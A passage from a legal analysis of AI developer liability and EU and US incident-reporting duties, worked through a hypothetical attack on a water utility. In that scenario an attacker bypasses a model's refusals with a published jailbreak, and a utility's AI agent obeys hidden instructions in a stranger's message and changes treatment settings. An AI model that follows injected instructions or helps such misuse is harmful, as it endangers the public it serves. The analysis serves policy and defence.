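The constitutional defence is more serious. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that users have a right to receive its chatbots' speech, and compared the chatbots to songs, films and video games, whose makers had defeated earlier lawsuits over suicides. The court in *Winter* had worried that liability for a book's contents would stop people from writing about anything that might lead to an injury. A developer facing such liability might make its chatbot refuse to discuss medicines, firearms or network security at all, which would mostly hurt people with lawful reasons to ask.

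Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as Daily Journal reports, but she let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights in its defence. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported an early appeal on the issue in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The case settled without an appeals court ruling on it.

The claimants' best reply is that they are suing over conduct and design. In the FSU litigation, a widow told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge in the social media case similarly distinguished harmful content from harmful design. Meta had relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court recognised platforms' right to make editorial judgements about posts, but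 the judge found that the decision did not cover harm from design features.

That reasoning helps less against a chatbot, because a chatbot usually does harm through its answers, while endless scrolling can harm a child whatever the posts contain. If the claim is that ChatGPT should have answered the accused gunman differently, a court will find it hard to separate the design from the words. A claim that OpenAI should have sent the conversations to a human reviewer is easier to separate from the words, because it would not require ChatGPT to say anything different.

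When someone uses a model to commit a crime, claimants can also argue that the developer helped the criminal. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual that a contract killer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and no AI developer will concede that. Claimants would have a stronger case over malware than over advice, because another appeals court held in 2001 that the law may restrict what computer code does, even though code can be speech.

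### The user's crime as the superseding cause

A developer can also argue that the user's crime was the superseding cause of the harm, an independent later act that relieves earlier contributors of responsibility.

Criminals choose to commit their crimes, and many ordinary products help them do it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing the Islamic State with the same service as everyone else. That case concerned a statute on aiding terrorism, not product design, but product design cases raise a similar fear of unlimited responsibility.

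Another argument is economic. A safeguard against carelessness usually keeps working because careless users don't try to defeat it. Criminals do try, so each improvement may protect the public only until someone finds the next jailbreak.

According to Curley's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026), OpenAI argues in the FSU cases that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. It also says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage harm. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) also defends the company, arguing that the gunman's questions did not obviously show murderous intent.

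Claimants can rely on a long-standing exception under which a crime does not break the chain of responsibility if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct unreasonable. For example, the maker of a useless lock cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar. Safeguards against misuse likewise exist because some users will have criminal aims, so a developer that built one carelessly should not escape liability merely because a criminal defeated it.

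Much of this dispute depends on what OpenAI could foresee. The lawyers in the coordinated cases cite OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If only one in ten million were planning an attack, that would be more than 70 people. OpenAI can therefore foresee that some users will plan violence without knowing who they are. This general knowledge supports a claim that the company should have designed better safeguards, but a claim that it should have called the police about one person requires much more specific knowledge.

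The Chabba family tries to show that OpenAI could have had more specific knowledge. CyberScoop reports that ChatGPT could recall earlier conversations, and that the family alleges the chats together revealed a threat to the university even if single questions did not.

The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have stronger facts on this point. CNA's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had flagged the shooter's account before the attack, and that the families allege the company knew of the plan eight months ahead. Altman apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the authorities. OpenAI can still dispute how much the staff understood, and Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, expects free speech to be a major obstacle for the families.

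An identifiable victim can sometimes alert the company to a danger it didn't know about. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk her. OpenAI had suspended the man's account the day before she sued, and the judge ordered it to stay locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If a company reopened an account after a warning like this, it could hardly argue that a later attack was unforeseeable.

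American law generally requires both foreseeable harm and a special relationship before it imposes a duty to protect strangers. California's Supreme Court found such a relationship between a therapist and a dangerous patient in 1976, and claimants would have to persuade courts to extend the idea to a chatbot company and its users.

If liability depended only on what a company actually knew, companies would have a reason not to monitor accounts, because each human review could create the knowledge that a claimant needs to prove. Courts can avoid this by also considering what a reasonable developer would have discovered. A company that monitors carefully but misses a well-hidden plan should then have a stronger defense than one that never monitored at all.

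For a cyber attack, the developer's own capability tests will often make the general danger foreseeable. The victim must still prove that the model made a difference, so the comparison between novices with and without the model matters as much here as in Europe.

### Three bills on liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has written two model bills for states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* and the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*.

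| | AI LEAD Act | Product liability model bill | Catastrophic harm model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it would apply | Nationwide, if Congress passes it | In each state that adopts it | In each state that adopts it |
| What a claimant could rely on | Negligent design, failure to warn or strict liability | A defect under the state's existing tests, with added factors for frontier models | Catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, without proof of fault or defect |
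| Who could be liable | Developers and deployers | Developers, distributors and deployers | Frontier developers only |

The institute's product bill would settle whether a model is a product, since it covers models supplied as a service and treats their outputs as part of the product. Courts would have to consider whether safeguards were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable jailbreaks and against fine-tuning that removes refusals. They would also consider the quality and independence of the developer's tests. Developers would have to keep their records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that could not produce them.

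Under the bill, the original developer of an open-weight model would remain its manufacturer after someone else alters it if the developer knew, or should have known, that the release would enable the alteration. A developer could not escape that status by failing to consider fine-tuning, whereas the EU's test depends partly on what the manufacturer foresaw in its own risk assessment.

The other model bill would declare the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous, a legal category that includes activities such as blasting. It would apply if the harm includes at least 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. For five years after an open-weight release, the developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative.

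Under these thresholds, if an attack killed 99 people and crossed no other threshold, the victims' families would have to prove negligence or a defect, but they would not have to if it killed 100. The infrastructure category has no number, so lawyers would probably argue over how much disruption is significant.

The bill should also be clearer about whether it covers crimes committed with a model. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives help with a bioweapon as an example of the danger. The bill rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously, but it does not expressly rule out the defence that a human criminal was the superseding cause. A legislature that wants to cover misuse should add a sentence saying so.

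### The case for and against strict liability

The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few companies hold the evidence. Strict liability would remove that burden of proof and make the companies that profit from frontier models pay for the harm they cause.

The economist and lawyer Steven Shavell gave a more general reason in 1980. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has little reason to ask whether to carry on the activity at all. Strict liability makes it pay for that harm too, so a developer would have to count the remaining danger when deciding whether to release a model, not only when choosing its filters.

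But even strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer expects to pay at most $100 million, or 5% of that. As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked an uninsurable catastrophe, the court should award punitive damages that reflect that risk. This could change a company's behaviour before a catastrophe happens, though a jury would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never occurred.

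Opponents argue that a developer that must pay for all the harm a model causes, but receives only part of its benefit, may withhold a model that does more good than harm. Insurers may also refuse to cover deliberate attacks because the losses have no practical limit, which would leave the market to companies that can afford the risk or recklessly ignore it.

The comparison with blasting is also imperfect. Courts usually classify an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it stays highly dangerous despite reasonable care and is not in common use. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, although only a few companies train frontier models.

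Mukherjee and Chang would keep liability tied to human fault but change how courts determine fault. A court would examine how the AI system pursued goals, what it could predict and what safety measures its makers had built in, then trace responsibility among the developer, the deployer and the user. This approach could help when an agent takes steps nobody ordered, but it would still require the evidence that the institute says victims cannot get.

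The argument for strict liability is strongest when a model escapes from its developer's own tests, because the developer controls the test, the victim can do nothing to prevent the harm, and no criminal user has intervened. It is weakest when a skilled criminal uses a carefully protected model to do something another tool could have done. A legislature could start with strict liability for escapes and keep a defect test for misuse.

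### Protection for certified developers

Some proposals would give developers legal protection if an approved private body had certified their models. This could persuade companies to accept outside testing, and small developers would know in advance which precautions are enough. But developers would pay the certifiers and could choose the most lenient one. A certificate could also remain in force after its test results are out of date, since a new jailbreak may appear the day after testing ends.

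An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. That defence may not have survived into the act as signed, and courts are reluctant to infer immunity from a certification scheme. A developer should therefore plan on having no protection unless the final text expressly grants it.

Without such a clause, a certificate is only evidence of care. Under the Restatement, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance counts in the maker's favour, but a court can still find the product defective. Both of the institute's bills would likewise leave a compliant developer open to liability.

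Medical device law is a useful guide for stronger protection. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval blocks many state claims over devices that have passed a rigorous safety review. In 1996 it had refused the same protection to a device that regulators cleared mainly because it resembled one already on the market. Protection for AI developers could similarly cover only the model version and dangers that the certifier tested. For each danger, protection should end once the developer learns that the safeguard no longer works and has had reasonable time to fix it.

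## One attack on a water utility followed through all the duties

In a hypothetical case, 30 residents of a town in the EU fall ill in March 2027 after someone interferes with the treatment of their drinking water. The utility spends €1.5 million replacing damaged equipment. Emergency water supplies, the investigation and lost income cost it another €2.5 million, so it loses €4 million in all. The 30 residents lose €20,000 each, or €600,000 in total.

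In version A, the attacker was a paying customer of a hosted frontier model and used it to plan the attack. The attacker bypassed the model's refusals with a jailbreak published three weeks earlier, then got in through a remote-access system that the utility had left open to the internet.

In version B, the utility runs an AI agent that reads incoming messages and can change treatment settings. A software firm built the agent on another company's hosted frontier model. An outsider sent a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent carried them out.

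NIS2 covers the utility, and the country has implemented the Product Liability Directive. The model and the agent first reached the EU market in January 2027, and the model's developer has signed the Code of Practice.

### The utility reports first

Under Article 23 of the European Union's NIS2 directive, the utility must send an early warning to the national computer security incident response team or another competent authority within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. It must state in the warning whether it suspects a malicious act. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must add an initial assessment of the incident's severity and impact. It must then submit a final report on the cause and the remedies within a month of submitting that assessment.

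An incident is significant if it could cause severe disruption or considerable harm to other people, so the utility would have to report the attack even if nobody had fallen ill yet. The response team should reply to the report within 24 hours where possible, with advice on limiting the damage if the utility asks.

The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive sets a similar timetable for operators the state has designated as critical. They must send a first notice within 24 hours, unless they are operationally unable to, and a detailed report within a month where relevant. The directive leaves cyber security to NIS2, which requires the authorities to share what critical operators report, so one notice may be enough. If the attacker also copied customers' personal data, the utility normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

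### The software firm reports the flaw in its agent

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. An early warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users how to protect themselves, which matters more to other utilities running the same agent than the reports do.

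The time limit starts when the firm is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that someone has exploited the flaw. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* takes this test from the Commission's guidance, which allows time for the assessment but expects the firm to finish it as soon as possible. A customer's complaint can trigger the assessment, so the firm needs someone reading complaints at weekends.

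The firm sold a product that acts on strangers' messages, and the attacker exploited that. It would therefore be a poor reason for not reporting the attack that the weakness lies in the hosted model, which the Act does not cover. The attack may also count as a "severe incident" under the Act, because it affected the product's ability to protect an important function. In that case the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

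Manufacturers file notifications through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must type each one into a web form and send it to the right national response team, usually the one in the country where they make their main decisions about product security. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a notification sent to the wrong team may be invalid and, if so, must be resubmitted. A firm should therefore work out which team to use before it has an incident.

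In version A, the Cyber Resilience Act probably requires no report, because the attacker used a connection that the utility had left open, not a flaw in a product, and the model is a hosted service. If the attacker had exploited a flaw in the remote-access software, the software's maker would have had to report it.

### The developer reports once it knows about its model's role

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Each deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

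The water attack is a serious breach, so the developer has five days to report it. The limit would be two days if the disruption were irreversible, which it probably isn't if the utility can restore the supply. The developer may not know by the second day whether the supply can be restored, and the Code lets it file an incomplete report, so filing within two days is safer.

A reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement is enough to require a report, even if the developer hasn't established a causal link. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

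| Who files | Rule and recipient | What starts the clock | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | NIS2: national response team or authority | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour notification |
| Maker of an exploited product | Cyber Resilience Act: national response team and ENISA | Reasonable certainty that someone has exploited the product | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a remedy is available |
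| Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Act and Code: AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm; updates every four weeks; final report 60 days after resolution |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system, from December 2027 | AI Act, Article 73: national market surveillance authority | Awareness of the incident, once a causal link is established or reasonably likely | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
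| Frontier developer | California: Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Frontier developer | New York, from January 2027: state authorities | Determination that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |

In version A, the utility does not know that the attacker used a model. Suppose the police find the attacker's chats on day 20 and contact the developer. In version B, the utility can see from its own logs that the agent changed the settings, and it calls the software firm the next day.

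| Days since discovery | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utility's early warning is due | Utility's early warning is due |
| 2 | | Software firm becomes reasonably certain that someone exploited its agent |
| 3 | Utility's fuller notification is due | Utility's fuller notification and the firm's early warning are due |
| 4 | | Firm tells the model's developer |
| 5 | | Firm's fuller notification is due |
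| 9 | | Developer's first report is due |
| 12 | | Firm releases a fix |
| 20 | Police contact the developer | |
| 25 | Developer's first report is due | |
| 26 | | Firm's final report is due |
| About 33 | Utility's final report is due | Utility's final report is due |

The developer has five days to report in both versions, but its report arrives 16 days later in version A. In the meantime, the published jailbreak may still work and the attacker's account may still be open. Signatories to the Code are supposed to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media, but a news story about the water supply wouldn't mention a model if nobody yet knew that one was involved.

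The national response team could close some of this gap by asking the main developers to search their records for the utility's name. NIS2 does not expressly require this, and the searches would expose some innocent conversations, including those of the utility's own engineers. Still, a search limited to one named target and the few weeks before an attack seems justified if it finds the account on day 2 instead of day 20.

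### Where the reports overlap

In version B, three companies describe the same attack to the authorities within nine days. Each report covers the date, the harm, the suspected cause and the measures taken. The utility also explains what happened to the water supply, the software firm describes the flaw, and the developer describes the model's part in the attack. The companies should agree on a shared timeline of facts, because both the regulators and the residents' lawyers will take an interest in any unexplained contradiction between two reports.

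NIS2, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act all provide that notifying an incident does not itself increase a company's liability. Under the Code, a report is likewise not an admission of wrongdoing. These rules protect only the act of reporting. If the utility reports that it had left its remote access open for a year, a resident can still try to prove that fact in court.

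The Code requires a developer to keep its incident records for at least five years. An injured resident may have up to ten years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, so a developer that deletes the records as soon as the Code allows could lack that evidence when the resident sues.

### The American deadlines might never start

The difference in what counts as an incident matters more than the difference in deadlines, although California's 15 days look slower than the EU's deadlines and New York's 72 hours look faster. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For a cyber attack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. Version A meets none of these conditions, because a person ran the attack, 30 people fell ill and the total loss was €4.6 million. New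 York's definitions largely follow California's, so the developer would probably have nothing to report in either state.

It is less clear whether California's law covers Version B. The law also applies to loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and an agent that obeys a stranger is arguably out of its owner's control. The developer could reply that the model followed instructions as usual and that the fault was in the agent, which let the model read a stranger's instructions.

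American agencies have also published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions it wasn't told to take, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The practices concern training and evaluation, so they wouldn't cover an agent working in a water utility.

### The EU has not adopted a single reporting point

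ENISA's single reporting platform covers only reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission has proposed a broader one as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, it would also cover NIS2, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, data protection law, and the rules for finance and electronic identification. The AI Act is not on this list. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE wants the EU to add it (*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now*, 2026).

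Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several governments objected to an EU-level portal because they considered it too complex and a possible danger to national security. The security concern is understandable, since a portal that collects new reports of unrepaired flaws from every member state would be an excellent target for spies.

On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to seek one entry point in each state instead, with ENISA running an information point. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported on 24 November that negotiations still had to wait for the European Parliament's position. The AI part of the same package has already become law, but that does not mean the reporting part has.

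Even if the Council's version becomes law, it will only partly simplify reporting. The utility could use one national portal for its NIS2 and data protection reports. The software firm might have to use another country's portal, and the developer would still write separately to the AI Office. The Commission's original proposal would have left the NIS2 deadlines unchanged, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a personal data breach, so the utility's two reports would be due on different days.

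### What product liability can recover

The Product Liability Directive covers at most €600,000 of the €4.6 million in losses, or 13%. Only natural persons can claim under it, so it doesn't cover the utility's €4 million, which includes the equipment that the attack destroyed. The residents must still prove a defect or have the court presume one.

The residents may find it easiest to claim that the water itself was the defective product. Recital 16 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) confirms that raw materials such as water are products. People are entitled to expect tap water that doesn't make them ill, and if the water was already unsafe when it left the works, it doesn't matter that a criminal caused the defect. On this argument, the utility is the manufacturer and owes the residents €600,000 in both versions, even if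 its security was excellent. No court has yet applied the new Directive to such a case.

A claim against the model's developer in version A is much harder to win. Even if a court treated the unfixed jailbreak as a defect, many attackers could probably have succeeded without the model because the remote-access system was open.

In version B, the residents have a good claim against the software firm over the security weakness in its agent. The Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements do not apply yet, so the residents can't rely on them for a presumption of defect. The developer is also liable if its model was a defective component, although it could blame the firm for letting an agent that reads strangers' messages control water treatment.

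The residents can demand the full sum from any liable company, and their choice matters a great deal to the companies because of the contract terms.

### What contract and negligence do with the rest

In version A, the utility has no contract with the developer. The only contract concerning the model was between the developer and the attacker. The utility could sue the attacker, who is unlikely to have €4 million.

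In version B, the utility pays the software firm €150,000 a year, and the contract caps the firm's liability at one year's fees. The utility therefore recovers €150,000, less than 4% of its own loss. Many countries refuse to enforce such a cap if the supplier caused the harm deliberately, and some also refuse for gross negligence. A firm that had ignored earlier warnings about the same flaw might lose its protection in those countries.

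The cap doesn't bind the residents. If they sue the software firm, it must pay the full €600,000. If they sue the utility and the utility then asks the firm for a contribution, the firm may be able to rely on the cap, if the wording allows it. The same injury could cost the firm €600,000 or nothing extra, depending on whom the residents sue. A utility should negotiate an exception to the cap for injuries to the public.

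In version A, the utility might win a negligence claim against the developer, but its chances depend on the country. German law generally lets a company sue for carelessly caused damage to its property, including the equipment, but not for purely financial loss. French law has no general rule against recovering purely financial loss. In either country, the utility must show that the developer was careless and that this caused the attack to succeed.

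The court would probably also reduce the award because the utility had left its remote access open. If the court allowed a claim for the €1.5 million of equipment and held the utility 70% responsible, the utility would receive €450,000, after a lawsuit that could take years.

### What insurance pays

A utility with three insurance policies can still have a gap in its coverage. Property insurers often exclude damage from malicious cyber attacks, and cyber insurers often exclude physical damage and bodily injury, so the destroyed equipment may fall under neither policy.

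Cyber policies can also exclude attacks by states. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. An attack on one town should not meet that threshold, but some policies use broader wording, and the insurer may dispute who was behind the attack.

Exclusions for AI are newer. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG and Great American also asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said in late 2025 that it had no plans to use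 them.

These are American clauses, and a European utility's policy may contain nothing similar. At renewal, its managers should check whether any exclusion covers only generative AI or all AI, and whether it covers only the utility's own AI or anyone's. An exclusion limited to the utility's own AI would not affect version A, but one for any loss connected with AI could remove cover there too, even though the utility had never heard of the chatbot involved.

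Some insurers cover AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's began backing policies for chatbot errors in 2025. Some cyber insurers expressly state that an attack on an AI system counts as a cyber attack, which would help the utility in version B.

Suppose the utility's cyber insurance policy pays up to €2 million for emergency costs and lost income. Its liability policy covers injuries to the public but excludes injuries caused by AI that the utility uses. Suppose also that the residents claim against the utility, the contractual cap applies, and the utility recovers nothing in negligence.

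| Who finally bears the loss | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | €2 million | €2.45 million |
| Utility's insurers | €2.6 million | €2 million |
| Software firm | Not involved | €150,000 |
| Model's developer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Residents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | €4.6 million | €4.6 million |

The residents do well because the utility has to pay them and has the money to do so. If it didn't, they would need the harder claims against the firm or the developer. The developer pays nothing in either version unless someone proves that its model was defective or that it was careless. If the residents did prove a defect, the developer could have to pay €600,000, and the rest of the loss would stay with those already bearing it.

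### The cheapest measure in version A

The utility could have closed its remote-access system to the internet for, say, €30,000. This would have stopped the attack whichever model the attacker used. Given the full loss of €4.6 million, the work is worth doing if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 0.65 percentage points. A manager who considers only the €2 million that the utility itself would bear needs a reduction of more than 1.5 points to justify the work. Insurance makes prevention look less worthwhile, unless the insurer charges more for an exposed system or refuses to cover it.

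Under NIS2, a large water supplier that fails to secure its network risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its turnover, whichever is higher.

The developer could have blocked the published jailbreak and closed the attacker's account. That would have been less certain to protect this town, since the attacker might have switched to another model, but it would also have protected every other possible victim. If it cost €3 million and worked equally well, it would be cheaper than securing remote access at more than 100 utilities. The developer's main reason to do it is a possible fine under the AI Act. Liability is a much weaker reason, since the residents could claim at most €600,000.

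### The cheapest measure in version B

The software firm could have shipped the agent with its permission to change treatment settings turned off. If the engineering cost €200,000 and the firm had 200 customers, that would be €1,000 per customer. A utility could still have turned the permission on later, but only by deliberate choice.

The firm had only a modest legal reason to take this step. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on secure default settings will not cover an agent sold in January 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it after the rule takes effect that December. The firm's contract limited the cost of failure to €150,000. The strongest incentive was the Product Liability Directive, because the residents could have sued the firm for the whole €600,000. A utility would have given the firm a better incentive by making safe defaults a condition of purchase.

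The developer could have trained its model to resist hidden instructions. The developer should do this because it helps, but no training has made a model reliably immune, so a water supply should not depend on such training.

The only measure available to the utility that would have worked in both versions was an independent interlock that blocks unsafe treatment settings. At €40,000, it costs more than closing the remote access or buying an agent with safe defaults, and it does not keep intruders out of the network. But if the utility had money for only one project, it should have chosen the interlock, because it would have prevented the illnesses whether the order came from a criminal, a deceived agent or a tired engineer.

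### Duties, evidence and gaps

| Version and party | Duty | Evidence the party needs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: utility | Secure its network and report under NIS2; compensate residents if the water was defective | Security reviews, access logs, tests of the interlock | No claim for its own loss under the Product Liability Directive, and no contract with the developer |
| A: model's developer | Reduce the risk of cyber misuse and report serious incidents under the AI Act | The date it learned of the jailbreak, its response, the attacker's account history | Its reporting clock may start weeks after the attack, and it may never pay for the harm |
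| B: utility | The same duties as in A, including control over what its agent may do | The agent's permissions, logs of its actions, the decision to connect it | The contractual cap and an AI exclusion can leave it with most of the uninsured loss |
| B: software firm | Report the exploited flaw and warn users under the Cyber Resilience Act; compensate residents if the agent was defective | Security tests with hidden instructions, reasons for the default permissions, dates of complaints and fixes | The Act's design requirements begin only in December 2027 and may never reach this version of the agent |
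| B: model's developer | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; compensate residents if the model was a defective component | Tests of resistance to hidden instructions, warnings it gave to the firm | It depends on the firm to learn of the attack, and the parties may dispute whether the model or the agent's design was at fault |
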